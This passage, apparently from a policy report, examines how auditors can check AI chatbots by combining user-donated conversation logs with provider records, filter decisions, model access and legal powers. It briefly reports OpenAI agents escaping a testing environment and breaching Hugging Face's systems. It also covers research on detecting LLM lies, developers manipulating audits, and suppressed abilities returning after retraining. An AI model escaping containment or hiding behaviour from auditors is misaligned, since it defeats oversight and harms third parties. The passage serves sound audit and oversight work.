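The auditor might also ask whether the model that answered the woman had passed the provider's safety tests. Her export gives only a general model name, so the auditor needs the provider's records to identify the exact version that answered her.

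Companies often test a change on a small random group of users before releasing it to everyone. If the auditor suspects that one of these experiments caused the missing warnings, the best evidence would be a list of the users in it, because random assignment separates the effect of the change from everything else that happened that month. Members don't know which experiments they were in, so the list has to come from the provider.

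Filter decisions are hidden too. Two chatbots, A and B, might each give users one dangerous answer in 1,000. A does so without a filter. B's model produces one dangerous answer in ten, but a filter blocks 99% of them. Users' logs would look the same for both, yet if B's filter broke down for a day, its rate of dangerous answers would rise a hundredfold. An auditor needs to see the blocked answers to find out how much a chatbot depends on its filter.

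Any question about scale, such as how many people got dangerous advice last month, depends on total usage. Some misuse is also visible only across many accounts. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe how Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines. The network's operators would have been very unlikely to share their data with a data trust or cooperative.

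An auditor needs the provider's internal test results to find out whether the provider knew about the missing warnings before release. A dated complaint can prove only that the provider heard about a failure after release.

Auditors need access to the model itself to answer some questions. Developers use further training to suppress harmful abilities, but Casper and colleagues report that retraining a model on a few new examples can bring them back. An auditor therefore has to retrain the model to find out whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover models that a company uses internally without releasing them, and a pool would have no records of those models.

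### Why more querying doesn't fill the gap

Casper and colleagues argue that asking a chatbot more questions to work around these gaps isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A chatbot accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors concentrate on those they expect to matter and can miss unusual failures. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the chatbot to explain its answers is little help, because language models' explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning.

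In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to conservatives and liberals. Queries can turn up examples of pandering but can't show that it never happens. An auditor who can see the model's internal activity could test whether a classifier can predict from that activity whether a user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way.

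Pooled logs overcome part of this objection because the questions come from users, not an auditor. But the logs still consist of inputs and outputs, so the points about filters and internal activity also apply to them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats querying as the minimum for any audit and adds that limiting auditors to outputs avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than outputs, so it is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument.

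Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure when more access pays off. They trained neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model each could see, how much data it had and how large it was. The results depended heavily on the task:

- **Fairness.** The auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More data or a larger auditor could each reduce the error by up to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by at most 0.03.
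- **Manipulation.** The auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, an auditor that saw only final predictions scored 0.5 however much data it had. Full access raised the average to about 0.69.
- **Lying.** The auditor had to tell lies from honest answers by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the models' internal layers, it scored 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer, 0.98.

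The fairness result is encouraging for a pool of conversations. The evidence of whether a chatbot gives older users worse advice is in its answers, so an auditor can make up for limited access to the model with more conversations. The first two tasks used small models with only five input features, so the exact figures won't apply to chatbots, but the explanation probably does.

The experiment on lying also shows the limits of inside access. When Goyal and colleagues tested the auditors on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lies, more access made the results worse.

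### When the provider agrees to share data

A provider can hand over too little data to be useful. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicted who would reoffend and slightly disadvantaged Black defendants. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people wrongly suggested that the model disadvantaged White defendants, as did a quarter of samples of 500 people.

When just 1% of the values in the most important fields were missing for the disadvantaged group, more than a quarter of the estimates fell outside the original margin of error. Synthetic records, which are generated to resemble real ones, were even less reliable and understated any gap between the groups that the real records showed. A steward or regulator should therefore refuse them as a substitute.

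Simple counts of right and wrong predictions for each group were much more reliable. They usually stayed accurate after the researchers added noise to protect privacy, unless the sample was small or the noise very strong. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relied entirely on such counts to investigate an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to detect childcare benefit fraud. Its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

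With totals, however, auditors can answer only the questions someone thought to ask in advance. An auditor who received a count of missing drug warnings couldn't check how many of those users had mentioned their medicines months earlier. Auditors who don't know which fields exist also find it hard to notice that one is missing. Members' exports offer a partial check, because any field that appears in them should also be in the provider's records.

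### Anthropic's pilot

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously allowed public, independent studies of its usage data.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the pilot, in which each group got results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot, while METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool.

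The researchers wrote questions, such as whether Claude pushed back on the user, and a tool called Anthropic Insights had Claude answer them for every conversation in the sample. The researchers never saw the conversations. They received totals for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, the tool grouped similar answers into clusters and gave the researchers a description of each cluster and its size. It dropped clusters that contained too few conversations or accounts.

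The groups had real independence in choosing their questions, designing their studies and drawing conclusions. Their agreements limited Anthropic's review to users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic could not block a finding for being embarrassing. It requested some corrections to descriptions of its method, and has published the exact outputs the groups received.

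The early findings go beyond what a pool could easily produce. Stanford found that people delegated consequential work to Claude in over half of conversations. Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Anthropic chose a period that included a model release so that METR could compare use before and after it.

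Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster before sharing it, and edited or removed a few:

| Group | Clusters edited or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question. Anthropic removed all of its results because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic says it shared most evidence of misuse and withheld only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards. Withholding those descriptions is sensible in a public release, but a safety auditor would particularly want to see them.

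Anthropic kept control of almost everything else. It chose groups it already knew, drew the samples, ran the tool and paid for the runs. Its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share. Claude did the judging, even when the question was about its own behaviour. The samples excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so they could not show how Claude behaves inside a hospital's software, for instance. METR's sample was even narrower because it included only consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

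To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London the clusters, $1,000 of Claude credits and two weeks to identify someone. They identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the link exposed no person or small group, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster.

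That would make rare failures even harder to find. A mistake that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, and the tool would probably drop such a small cluster. Because the tool processes each conversation separately, it also would not connect the woman's question about ibuprofen with what she had said about warfarin in March. Anthropic warns against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is, because Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one.

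Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that mistakes in the categories are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them. The groups practised on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. If members of a pool donated their Claude conversations and let researchers read them, the researchers could test their questions on conversations much closer to real traffic.

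The pilot gave outsiders far more than most providers offer, but it depended on Anthropic's consent. The company found it slow and expensive to run and has not decided how far to expand it.

### Access under EU law

In the EU, some access will no longer be voluntary for the provider. Once OpenAI's extra duties under the Digital Services Act begin in January 2027, it will need a yearly independent audit of ChatGPT. The European Commission and Ireland's Media Commission will also be able to force it to disclose data so they can check its compliance, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The first platforms under these rules had a year to complete their first audits, so ChatGPT's may not be finished until early 2028.

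The Act's route for vetted researchers could also help. The European Commission lists harm to users' physical and mental well-being among the systemic risks they may study, so a study of dangerous drug advice could plausibly qualify. According to Agence Europe, the national regulator decides on the technical, legal and organisational arrangements for access. The platform must publish a catalogue of its data, and the rules allow for secure access environments (MLex, *VLOPs, search engines must ensure data access for researchers, EU rules say*, 2025). The catalogue could be very useful, because researchers can't request filter records without knowing that they exist.

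Researchers have begun to use this route. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch now has vetted access for a study of how Google's AI summaries affect news sites. AlgorithmWatch had earlier closed its Instagram project under pressure from Facebook.

It is less clear whether researchers can use this route to get ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election, where the Act should cover a request to name the candidates but may not cover a discussion of whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine point to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging service. However, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions. A researcher who wanted the ibuprofen conversations could therefore argue that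 the Act covers them, but OpenAI could fight the request. ChatGPT was also the first generative AI service designated this way, so researchers can't yet count on the same route for its rivals.

Even regulators have sometimes needed a provider's consent to access a model. In May 2026 the Commission welcomed OpenAI's intention to let it examine GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide its Mythos system (Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026)). The Commission's power to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of such models was due to begin only that August.

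### Incident reports and compulsory audits

Companies must report some failures without being asked. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues consider the definition narrow. The law is aimed at events such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, so a bad answer about a painkiller almost certainly would not count, even though the woman's stomach bleed was a bodily injury.

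The EU's AI Act is broader, requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health. But a provider can report only the incidents it knows about, and a member who is hospitalized may tell the steward and not the provider. The steward could pass such cases to both the provider and the regulator, and the regulator could then check whether the provider had reported them.

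Even a major incident can fall outside the reporting rules. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues write that this did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. Three outside researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A pool of user data would have held no evidence of the breach, because it did not happen in a user's conversation.

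Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law otherwise resembles California's, so the audits will probably focus on catastrophic risks and may never cover everyday medical advice.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, evidence from outside the company would be a valuable check on what the company tells auditors.

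Congress is considering three major AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Matching the evidence to the question

The table assumes that the steward has confirmed that members' copies are genuine.

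| Audit question | Value of the pool | What the provider would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Has the chatbot given a real user this dangerous answer? | Suffices | Nothing |
| Did the same members get worse answers after a certain date? | Suffices | Nothing |
| How many users got dangerous advice last month? | Helps | Total usage and a random sample of conversations |
| Did a new model, prompt or experiment cause the failures? | Helps | Exact versions, system prompts and experiment assignments |
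| Did the filter miss a dangerous answer, or flag it and let it through? | Helps | Filter decisions |
| Are the logs that the provider gave the auditor complete? | Helps | The logs |
| Did the provider's testers find the problem before release? | Adds nothing | Internal test results |
| Could retraining bring back an ability that safety training suppressed? | Adds nothing | The model |

### An audit that uses both sets of records

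In the hypothetical pool, about 400 conversations a month involve both a blood thinner and a painkiller. Suppose the chatbot leaves out the warning in 8 of them one month and 24 the next. If the failures come from different members, the increase from 2% to 6% is probably too large to be chance. The auditor still wouldn't know the cause, or whether the provider's other users have the same problem.

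Before anyone tells the provider, the steward should protect its copies from accusations of tampering. It can calculate a hash of each conversation, a short code that changes if anybody edits the text, and leave the hashes with an independent lawyer.

A regulator, or an auditor with legal powers, then demands an index of every conversation that month in which a user who had ever mentioned a blood thinner asked about a painkiller. The index contains message identifiers and times but no text. The demand describes the conversations without naming any members, so the provider doesn't know which entries the auditor can check.

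Suppose the index has four million entries. The auditor can use the message identifiers in members' exports to look up their 400 conversations. If the provider had left out a share d of all entries at random, the chance that n member conversations would all still be there is:

(1 − d)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries were missing, the chance of finding all 400 would be only about 2%. A complete match would therefore be good evidence that the provider had not left out many conversations.

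A provider with something to hide would remove failures, so checking the index for the members' 24 failures is a better test. If the provider had deleted half of all failures, the chance of all 24 remaining would be about one in 17 million. If it had deleted 10%, the chance would be 8%.

These figures assume that the provider is as likely to delete a member's conversation as anyone else's. But the provider knows who has recently exported their history, so it could delete only other people's conversations. Half the members could make this riskier for the provider by waiting to export until it has delivered the index. The pool also can't test whether the index covers groups with no members, such as people who use the chatbot through an employer's account.

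A gap wouldn't prove that the provider had hidden anything. The member might have deleted the chat or forged it, or the provider's search might have missed a misspelled drug name. The auditor should ask the provider to explain each gap before accusing it of anything.

Next, the regulator draws 20,000 entries at random and demands the provider's full logs for them and for the members' 400 conversations. The auditor compares the provider's logs of the members' conversations with the steward's sealed copies, which would reveal any changes to the text. Most of the other users never agreed to an audit, so the auditor should read their conversations in a secure environment and take away only totals.

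Imagine that 800 of the 20,000 answers lack the warning. The true rate is then about 4%, so the pool had overstated it. Across four million conversations, that means about 160,000 missing warnings a month. The logs also reveal that 1,000 of the 20,000 conversations belonged to an experiment with shorter answers:

| | Conversations | Missing warnings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the experiment | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
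| Outside it | 19,000 | 300 | 1.6% |

If the provider assigned users to the experiment at random, the auditor can conclude that the shorter answers caused most of the missing warnings. The pool could not have shown this alone, but without it the regulator might not have known what to request.

The Commission might be able to demand these records from OpenAI once the company's new duties apply, but only if the Digital Services Act covers the chat function. In the United States, an auditor would currently need a court order or the provider's consent.

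Members' copies of the model's answers protect against one kind of deception that defeated the simulated auditors in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. Those auditors had to rely on the developer's account of how the model had responded. The provider couldn't easily substitute a better answer if members had a record of the original.

The members' copies can't confirm fields that members never saw. A provider could hand over a genuine conversation with a false experiment label or filter record. The auditor can still make some checks. About 5% of the members' conversations should belong to the experiment, as in the random sample, and any refusal that a member saw should match an entry in the filter records. The auditor could also put members' questions to the same model version, with and without the instruction to be brief, and see whether the warnings disappear about as often as they do in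 the logs. This works only if the provider still has that version, so the regulator should require the provider, in its first demand, to keep it until the audit ends.
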